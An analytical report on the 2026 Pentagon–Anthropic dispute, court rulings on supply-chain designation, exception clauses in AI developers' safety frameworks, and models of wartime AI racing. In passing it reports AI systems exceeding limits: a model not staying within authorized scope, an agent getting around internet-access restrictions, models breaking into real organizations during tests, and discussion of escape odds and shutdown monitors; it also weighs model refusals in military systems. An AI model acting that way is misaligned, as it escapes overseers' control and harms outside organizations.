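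On their face, these limits match or exceed the two that the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic. The wording may explain why the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI. The part of the agreement that OpenAI published in February let the Pentagon use the technology for all lawful purposes, and banned using it to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. If that wording still applies, the Pentagon could loosen the ban by changing its policy. Anthropic wanted a restriction that would hold even if the policy changed.

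In a leaked internal memo, Amodei similarly criticized the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater." He was attacking a competitor, and outsiders cannot check either company's account because OpenAI's full contract is not public. The Pentagon may also have accepted comparable limits from OpenAI because it found OpenAI easier to work with, in which case the dispute was more about which company was asking for the restrictions than about the restrictions themselves.

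### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

The federal appeals court in Washington wrote in an April 2026 order that the Pentagon had used Claude "in connection with various military operations" since 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Much less is public about individual operations. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, says the US military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation in which it captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has publicly established what Claude did there.

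Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software contractor. Lin found no record of what the executive was worried about or of any attempt to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object. The appeals court took the episode more seriously. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the judges cited a disagreement over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure how the model would perform.

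The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump announced the ban. Fox News reported that the military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans make the final decisions, but the confirmation does not name a model. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April, Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* said Claude was still in use in the conflict. These reports are second-hand, though they fit the six-month phase-out.

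The Pentagon had good reason not to remove working software as a war began. But it kept a product that Michael had just called an unacceptable threat, which suggests that officials feared losing Claude more than they feared sabotage. Replacing Claude was slow, and a war could be over before the work was done. In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days, so the deadline fell around the start of September. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), officials still expected on 11 September to need until October to move all classified AI work elsewhere.

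### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while she considered the case. The administration then removed the labels covered by her order and let federal employees and contractors resume using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The other designation stayed in force and kept Claude out of Pentagon contracts.

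On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend that designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial loss for one company against having a court manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI "during an active military conflict." This is the clearest sign in the dispute that war changed a legal outcome, but the decision was only interim, and Lin had ruled the other way during the same war.

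Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. The statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, requires that the danger come from an "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She held that Congress was concerned with covert attacks, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms is not an adversary. By then the government had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could access deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

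The judge also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Her evidence included a memorandum in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." She also found that the government had punished the company without first giving it a chance to respond, and that Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would fail. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had provided the required risk assessment, although the regulations assigned that task to the Pentagon's intelligence chief.

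Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had no power to order agencies to stop using its products, because the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. Although her ruling protected Anthropic from punishment, it left the Pentagon free to buy from another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation 2 to 1. The statute in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic's ability to train Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough to create such a risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Katsas accepted Lin's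 reading of the statute in her case as reasonable and distinguished the two laws by their wording.

Katsas disagreed with Lin about why the government had acted. He reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and excluded the company only when it refused a contract term. He accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of every system that used Claude. He worried most that a defense system might "fail to engage" because the model inside it had refused.

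The evidence for that fear was weak. According to the majority, built-in restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. Lin's order describes one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon had its own version and tested each new model before deploying it, although testing cannot reveal every request that a model might refuse.

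Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by President George H. W. Bush, dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously," and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." According to National Law Review, a software company might also count as a risk under the ruling if it can send customers updates or cut them off for not paying.

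On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had made a law aimed at hostile foreign actors presumptively apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

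The Pentagon had not softened its position either. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His account does not match the facts the government left uncontested in California, which were that only the restrictions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare remained in dispute.

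### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses AI but not the chief executive of a software company. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations."

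Concerns about reliability strengthen this argument. Commanders plan around their equipment, and a model that refuses an order in combat could get people killed even if its makers meant well. Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model, but that does not fully answer the concern, because the model's training could still cause it to refuse. In a long war the Pentagon would also need new versions regularly, and each could bring new refusals. But any developer's model could have these problems, so replacing Anthropic would not remove them.

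Anthropic's best argument is that it knows its product's defects better than the customer does. An aircraft maker can likewise tell the air force not to fly a plane in icy weather without claiming command of the air force. Amodei presented the restriction on autonomous warfare as a judgment about what Claude could reliably do. The argument fits surveillance less well. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information than its users intended, but it also objected on principle, and a more accurate model would make the surveillance more effective.

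The punishment may also discourage safety work at other companies, because a developer could reasonably conclude that leaving out a restriction is safer than having to defend it. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, supported Anthropic's petition for a rehearing. In a brief quoted by MeriTalk, they warned that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation."

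Much of the government's argument supports ending the contract, which Anthropic had offered to help with. It gives less support for telling every federal agency to stop using Claude, and none for forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic, an order the government conceded no statute authorized. The difficult case, between these extremes, is when Claude reaches the military inside another company's product. The Pentagon then has a real interest in controlling what its contractors use, even if it has no contract with Anthropic.

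### How a buyer gets its way without an order

The Pentagon wanted AI without the two restrictions, and other companies were willing to sell it, so it switched suppliers. It did not need to win an argument about the DPA, force engineers to work or take anyone's model weights. Anthropic kept the restrictions in its policy but lost the customer they were meant for. They no longer limit most military work, because the military uses other models for it. The result is close to an override, although no one forced Anthropic to drop the restrictions.

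The cost to Anthropic was large but bearable. The company estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense-related customers and cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Yet it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq in November, according to Adevărul. Lin's injunction had blocked the harshest measures by then, so the listing does not show that they were harmless. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts might have given in.

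Hegseth's order to contractors could have done far more damage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, and all three also sell to the military. If the order had survived and they had obeyed it, Anthropic might have lost the computers it needs to train and run its models. A purchasing decision would then have been nearly as coercive as a seizure. A court stopped the order because no law authorized it, but Congress could pass such a law in wartime.

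This kind of pressure works only if the buyer can find a good substitute. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, and the government soon wanted to use it to find software flaws. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and press reports cited in Lin's order described agencies beginning to deploy the model. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment." At the same time, the administration was defending its designation of Anthropic in court. If one developer were clearly ahead during a war with China, the Pentagon could not buy an equally good model elsewhere, so it would have to accept the developer's terms or try to compel it.

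The dispute is weak evidence about how much a great-power war would add to the pressure on AI developers. The Pentagon made its demand in peacetime and carried out its threat the day before a regional war, so the pressure of fighting cannot explain the original decision. Both restrictions also concerned how the customer used Claude. Hegseth did not ask Anthropic to weaken its protections against theft, skip tests for dangerous abilities or resume paused training.

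The D.C. Circuit's reading of the law could nevertheless apply to safeguards of that kind. If training a model to refuse tasks is manipulation whatever the motive, then a developer that trains its model to refuse help with biological weapons has manipulated it. A developer that attaches a monitor able to stop the model mid-task, as OpenAI did with Astra, may have done so too. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas warning of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly." But the purpose of such a monitor is to shut down a model that has started to act on its own. Under this ruling, the Pentagon could exclude a supplier that insisted on one.

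Competition between suppliers could matter most when a safeguard takes time to build. Suppose the developer in the earlier example is still ten weeks from finishing its model's promised protections, and a rival offers the Pentagon a comparable model in three weeks. The Pentagon would then need neither a rated order nor a waiver. The cautious developer could finish its work as its framework requires, while the military used the rival's model in the war with whatever protections the rival had built.

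## Clauses that let developers relax their own commitments

A cautious developer that lost military work to a faster rival might be able to catch up without breaking its safety framework. Several companies' frameworks include exception clauses that let them relax a promised safeguard under stated conditions, and every company can rewrite its framework altogether. If a government wants a model sooner, the developer's own policy may therefore already permit faster delivery.

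### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic modeled the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective in September 2023, on the rules for handling dangerous microbes. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with requirements for securing the model's weights and deploying it. The company promised to pause when its protections fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

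The same document contained an emergency clause. Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and if AI was useful in stopping that actor. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with government authorities, and would make its case publicly "to the extent possible."

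Neither war with China nor a Chinese lead in AI would meet these conditions by itself, because the rival's recklessness had to threaten the whole world. The company also had to consult the government, whose officials might talk a frightened company out of overreacting in peacetime but might themselves be asking for the model during a war.

In a footnote to its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic also said it could lower a model's safety level if society's defenses improved, but not because other companies' models were dangerous too. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom."

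By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic had accepted much of that excuse. It said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. The other developer did not have to be a rogue state, and Anthropic did not have to consult officials. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and to press the US government for regulation.

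Anthropic had previously promised to hold back unless an exception applied. Under version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, it promises to hold back only in particular situations. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. The policy therefore lists what Anthropic will do itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide list unilaterally.

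The current version, 3.4, commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost or that has helped double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are containing the risk, it must delay until it matches them. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so.

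*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, plays down how much the new version departs from earlier ones. He says the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The 2023 text only partly supports him. It let Anthropic make changes, but its emergency clause was far narrower than a general warning about careless competitors.

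Anthropic has also tended to revise commitments shortly before they would have constrained it. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for the fourth safety level before training models that needed the third. It dropped the general form of that promise in March 2025. In May it narrowed the range of malicious insiders that its third-level security had to stop, eight days before applying that level to a new model, Claude Opus 4. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and two weeks later it released version 3.0 of its safety policy.

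Anthropic gave reasons for all these changes, and some are persuasive, such as the point that dangerous abilities do not develop in groups that neatly match numbered levels. The timing suggests that a wartime change could look much like a peacetime one, with a new version number and a reasonable explanation in the changelog, though it does not prove that the company acted in bad faith.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

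OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework a "living document." The April 2025 version added a clause on competitors, which AiNews counted among the most consequential changes. It lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may do this only if overall risk does not increase. OpenAI must also rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2025 clause did not require its safeguards to stay more protective than a competitor's.

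OpenAI might not need the clause to relax its commitments. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards do not specify how confident OpenAI must be that they work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment." In a war, the company's leaders could accept weaker evidence that a safeguard works and approve the model without announcing that they had lowered the requirement.

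OpenAI does not appear to have published its rewritten framework by late November 2026, but it has described stricter practices in the meantime. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) promises a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, and the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

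Google DeepMind attaches a broader reservation to its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024 and revised twice in 2025. Google's adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols." Google can therefore depart from the framework without confirming a particular rival's conduct or staying safer than that rival.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 has no comparable competitor clause. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. But it measures a model's danger partly by how much the model adds to tools that people can already get, including openly available models. A careless release by another developer can therefore lead Microsoft to rate its own model as less dangerous.

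| Framework | Ground for relaxing safeguards | Who decides | What the company must publish | Government-only, classified and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust; consultation with governments | The policy change, and the case for it "to the extent possible" | Covers internal use; no exemption for government or classified use |
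| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Another developer passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Board, in consultation with the Trust | The change before it takes effect, and an acknowledgment of the overall risk | Covers internal use; the company expects to share evaluations of non-public models with a US agency |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | None needed outside the two situations that require delay | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust if rivals' risks play a major role | A redacted risk report every three to six months | Reports cover some internal models; no express rule for government-only models; national security redactions allowed |
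| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Another developer's high-risk model lacks comparable safeguards | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | An acknowledgment of the adjustment | Covers some internal use, and development at the Critical threshold; no general exemption for classified use |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Other organizations do not adopt similar protocols | Internal governance councils | No specific duty to announce a relaxation | Covers some large-scale internal use; no separate rule for classified use |
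| Microsoft (2025) | No competitor clause; compares the model with tools already available | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Framework updates "where appropriate" | No separate rule for classified use |

Anthropic's current policy has a gap for models built only for the government. Its risk reports cover the company's publicly deployed models and the riskiest models it uses internally. A model delivered only to the Pentagon fits neither category well. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, must check that major contracts are consistent with it, but the company does not have to publish the result.

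Anthropic could also loosen some safeguards for the military without using an exception clause. Its standard protections against biological and chemical misuse already let trusted users bypass the filters that block dangerous requests. A military laboratory with a legitimate defensive project could qualify in peacetime. During a war, the company might grant this trusted status to many more government users.

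California's SB 53 makes some framework commitments enforceable, but the two leading developers use separate documents to comply with it. OpenAI's official framework under the law is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic also handles the law's requirements outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development at the Critical threshold, California's attorney general would first have to show that the *Frontier Governance Framework* also contained that promise. SB 53 also lets a developer change its official framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore relax a safeguard and deliver the model up to a month before explaining the change.

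### If intelligence reports a reckless rival

Suppose the US and China are at war, and US intelligence reports that a Chinese lab is about to give the Chinese military a powerful model without safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a comparable model whose safeguards are unfinished.

Anthropic's current policy would not commit it to wait. The policy requires a delay in two situations, and neither would apply, because Anthropic could no longer claim clear evidence of a lead and would have evidence that at least one competitor was not containing the risk. Anthropic could still pause voluntarily, but it would not need an exception to proceed.

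Anthropic would still have to explain its decision. If that decision relied heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the risk report. The report would have to compare Anthropic's safeguards with those of competitors and describe the company's efforts to warn the public. Anthropic could redact national security information, but would have to disclose that it had done so. If the model was highly capable and the redactions kept outsiders from judging the risk, at least one outside reviewer would have to see a nearly complete version. The reviewer would have about 30 days to comment, but could not reveal classified information or stop the model's use.

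Some substantive promises would also remain. For example, Anthropic says it will keep its protections against help with biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as they are now. But it lists the stronger planned protections, such as security able to withstand a well-resourced state, among its recommendations for the industry, so proceeding without them in wartime would not break the policy.

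OpenAI would have a harder time relaxing its commitments. Its competitor clause requires it to confirm that a rival has built or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, so a prediction would not be enough. The proof might also be classified, which would make the change difficult to justify publicly. If OpenAI did confirm that a rival had done this, it could easily stay safer than a rival with no safeguards, but it would find it much harder to show that its own model did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

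Whether a rival's unprotected model justifies weaker safeguards depends on the kind of danger. If a rival has published a model that explains how to make a weapon, a second model with the same knowledge may add little danger. But a Chinese model on a closed military network does not help a terrorist in the United States, so it gives OpenAI no good reason to weaken the safeguards on its public products. The risk of losing control can also grow with each unprotected model. For example, if each model had an independent 10% chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape would be 10% with one model and 19% with two.

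In a war, officials would be more likely to argue that the model could help win it. OpenAI's clause does not list military advantage as a reason to relax a safeguard, so to accept that argument the company would have to read the clause more broadly than it is written or revise its framework. Anthropic's current policy gives the company more room because it allows weighing a model's risks against its benefits to the world. If officials convinced Anthropic that a model could shorten the war, the company could count that as a benefit.

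### How well companies keep promises in peacetime

The closest study of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues. They turned the eight promises that companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 into a detailed scoring rubric and applied it to what 16 companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

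These scores measure what companies disclose as well as what they do. A company with excellent security would score badly if it described none of it, and it may have good reasons for keeping the details secret. The scores still matter because outsiders would see even less in wartime. If researchers cannot tell in peacetime whether a company protects its weights, the company could weaken that protection during a war without attracting attention.

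Other studies examine the quality of the promises, which matters because a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still be unsafe. Lily Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*, an expert panel graded seven developers, and none got above a D for planning against existential risks.

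Companies have also missed deadlines. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI published only a draft in time, then missed its own May deadline for a final version, which appeared in August. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it. The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

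Anthropic's review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these failures posed minimal risk, and disclosed them anyway. But it responded to the late tests by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

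The record suggests that companies usually keep promises that require little sacrifice and that outsiders can check, such as publishing a document, although they can fall short even on these. There is less evidence about whether they would give up a major advantage to keep a promise, because until 2026 few companies had publicly faced that choice.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, and kept some smaller experiments on hold even after its largest training run had resumed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring also added a computing overhead of about 20%. That is a substantial burden for a company competing for scarce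 computing power.

In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, Reuters reported, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The company also paused other training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. On 18 November OpenAI still cited Astra as an example of a model it was holding back, and acknowledged that its new safety requirements were slowing releases.

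Anthropic also slowed down. Besides delaying its next model's training by six weeks, it reported in August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Earlier that summer, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests.

These decisions are better evidence than any compliance score, because both companies accepted delays while competing for customers and investors. They count against the view that developers always abandon caution once it hurts them commercially. But the companies had reasons beyond their old promises. They were responding to public failures that had harmed other organizations and could bring lawsuits, investigations and new regulation, so slowing down also protected their businesses.

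Both companies also slowed down in the same few months, so each gave the other less of an advantage than if it had paused alone. In a war with China, an American developer might be unable to tell whether Chinese developers had slowed down too. An accident on a military network might also stay secret, so there would be much less of the kind of public pressure that followed the Hugging Face attack.

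OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's six-week delay were also shorter than the ten weeks the developer in the earlier example needs. The companies have shown they will accept delays of several weeks after a serious failure, but they have not yet had to decide whether to keep a working model from soldiers in combat because its safeguards might be inadequate.

### The White House accord

President Trump also signed the September 2026 accord in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to police themselves. According to the Associated Press, the accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described it as "morally binding," but nobody can enforce it in court.

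The accord could still help before a war. An auditor who already knew a company's systems could warn its directors that a rushed release was dangerous, and a board committee would leave a record of who had approved it. The companies would also find it awkward to abandon promises they had recently made together at the White House.

The accord has a weakness in wartime because the companies made their promises to the president, who would also direct the war. If he asked a developer to skip an audit and deliver a model, he would be unlikely to object that it had broken its promise. Other companies could complain, but they might be facing the same request.

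### Whether employees could hold a company to its word

Employees have more direct power than an auditor, because a developer cannot easily replace the people who train and run its models. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. This shows that AI staff can overturn a board's decision, but it is poor evidence that they would do so for safety, since they sided with management against the board that was supposed to oversee it.

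In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to develop AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped the pledge in February 2025.

War would make such a protest harder. Some employees would see refusing to help as a betrayal of soldiers, others would fear being called disloyal, and many would not know what their company had agreed to. Anthropic promises to protect people who report violations of its policy and to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, but until July 2026 it had promised those reports to all staff with ordinary internal clearance. If a report contained classified information, the government would decide which employees could read it.

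A war with China could also remove many potential objectors. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 came from China, slightly more than came from the United States. A wartime government might bar many of them from sensitive work, whatever their views on safety. The company would then depend more on the researchers who remained, and each of them would be harder to replace.

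Resigning can also weaken a safeguard, since a company may run a dangerous model with less monitoring if the engineers who monitor it quit. They would have more influence if they stayed to finish the protections but refused to approve the model, especially if colleagues at rival companies did the same. If only one company's engineers refused, the Pentagon could buy from another developer, as it did when Anthropic would not drop its use restrictions.

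## When accepting more danger can look rational: a model and simulated crises

Officials who overrule a developer's engineers in wartime may fully understand that an unready model could cause a disaster. They may still want it because they think defeat is more likely than such a disaster, or nearly as bad. A short calculation shows when that choice makes sense and makes it easier to find the mistakes that could lead officials to accept too much danger.

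### The highest risk worth taking

Suppose a government can get a model sooner by dropping a safeguard. Let V be the loss from defeat and L the loss from an AI catastrophe. Having the model sooner cuts the chance of defeat by Δp, and dropping the safeguard adds r to the chance of catastrophe. A government that wants the smallest expected loss will drop the safeguard if

r × L < Δp × V.

The highest acceptable r is therefore Δp × V ÷ L. If the model cuts the chance of defeat by 5 percentage points, and a catastrophe would be twenty times as bad as defeat, the limit is 0.25%, or one in 400. If the true gain is only half a point, the limit falls to 0.025%. That is still more than eighty times the limit that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, later gave for the risk of igniting the atmosphere, which was about three in a million.

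Officials could easily use the wrong Δp. In the earlier example of the unfinished protections, a Pentagon that refuses to wait gains only ten extra weeks with the model, because it would have had it for the rest of the war anyway. A model that cuts the chance of defeat by 5 percentage points over a long war might cut it by only another half a point if it arrived ten weeks earlier, unless a decisive battle fell in those weeks. Officials who used the larger figure would accept ten times as much risk as the earlier arrival justifies.

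The rule also assumes that people can measure defeat and catastrophe on one scale. Someone who thinks a government should never gamble with human survival will reject that assumption or set L so high that hardly any military gain could justify the risk.

### What war does to the numbers

In peacetime, a better model can prevent defeat only if a war breaks out. Suppose officials see a 2% chance of war with China during the model's useful life. The 5-point gain is then worth a tenth of a point, and the limit on r is 0.005%. When war starts, the limit rises fiftyfold to 0.25%, even though the model is no safer.

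V can also grow during the war. At first, defeat might mean losing an ally or a contested island. After heavy losses, or if the enemy threatens the homeland, leaders may think defeat would ruin the country. If they judge defeat to be half as bad as an AI catastrophe, the limit rises to 2.5%. Leaders who expect to lose power after a defeat may also count their personal loss as part of the nation's loss.

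War probably raises r too. Soldiers may connect the model to weapons and enemy networks that its developer never tested it on, and tired engineers make more mistakes. But officials can see a battlefield emergency more easily than a slightly higher chance of losing control, so they may account for the emergency and overlook the increase in r. In his January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth made this kind of comparison without any numbers, ranking slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

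### Errors that favor taking the risk

If officials overestimate the enemy, they will also overestimate how much they need the model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their lack of caution largely on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. It adds that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI in the past, and recommends that any government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, spend heavily on assessing China's progress. Intelligence agencies also have an incentive to overestimate rivals, because missing a breakthrough could bring a public inquiry, while an exaggeration might never be discovered.

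A government may also leave foreigners out of L. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If a catastrophe would harm everyone equally, defeat would hurt only Americans, and American officials counted only Americans, L would fall from twenty times V to 0.8 times V, and the acceptable risk would rise from 0.25% to about 6%. Most of the harm would fall on people who have no vote in the decision, many of them in countries outside the war.

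The hardest number to estimate is r. To be 95% confident that the chance of a failure is below 0.25%, an engineer needs about 1,200 independent trials without one, and about 12,000 for 0.025%. Engineers can't run that many trials in real wars, and laboratory trials may not resemble the conditions the model will meet in combat. Estimating r is therefore a matter of judgment, and an official who wants the model can usually find an expert whose estimate falls below the limit. Secrecy makes such estimates harder to challenge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will increase secrecy and so hinder public debate about the dangers.

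Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that people who favor a race underestimate its danger, partly because racing leaves less time for safety research and makes nuclear relations less stable. They think these people also overestimate the value of winning, since the first country to build AGI might not gain a decisive advantage over the others. They would rather governments cooperated, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. The simple rule leaves out this option because it compares only dropping the safeguard with keeping it. Cooperation is harder to arrange once the two countries are fighting, although enemies have sometimes made limited agreements, such as prisoner exchanges.

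### How competition lowers safety

The rule also treats the enemy's behavior as fixed. In a real race, if one side takes a shortcut, the other has more reason to take one too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

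A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on the hostility between them, e. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

If two fully hostile teams with µ = 1 don't know how capable either team is and choose the same safety level, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point becomes one point more likely to win, and a win is worth the team's safety level, because that is the chance that its AI works. But the team also adds one point of disaster risk to the half of cases it would have won anyway. At any safety level above 0.5, the gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep lowering their safety until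 it reaches 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%, even though both teams would prefer a race in which both took full precautions. For n teams, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero when µ is at least as large as en.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
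|---|---|---|---|
| Two, fully hostile (e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two, half as hostile (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five, fully hostile (e = 1) | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Hostility between teams greatly increases the danger, and war increases hostility. Some leaders at war might even prefer a disaster to the enemy's victory, a case Armstrong and colleagues leave out. Adding teams usually increases the danger too. A wartime government could therefore reduce this source of danger by merging its country's AI developers, but the remaining race would be between the two most hostile teams.

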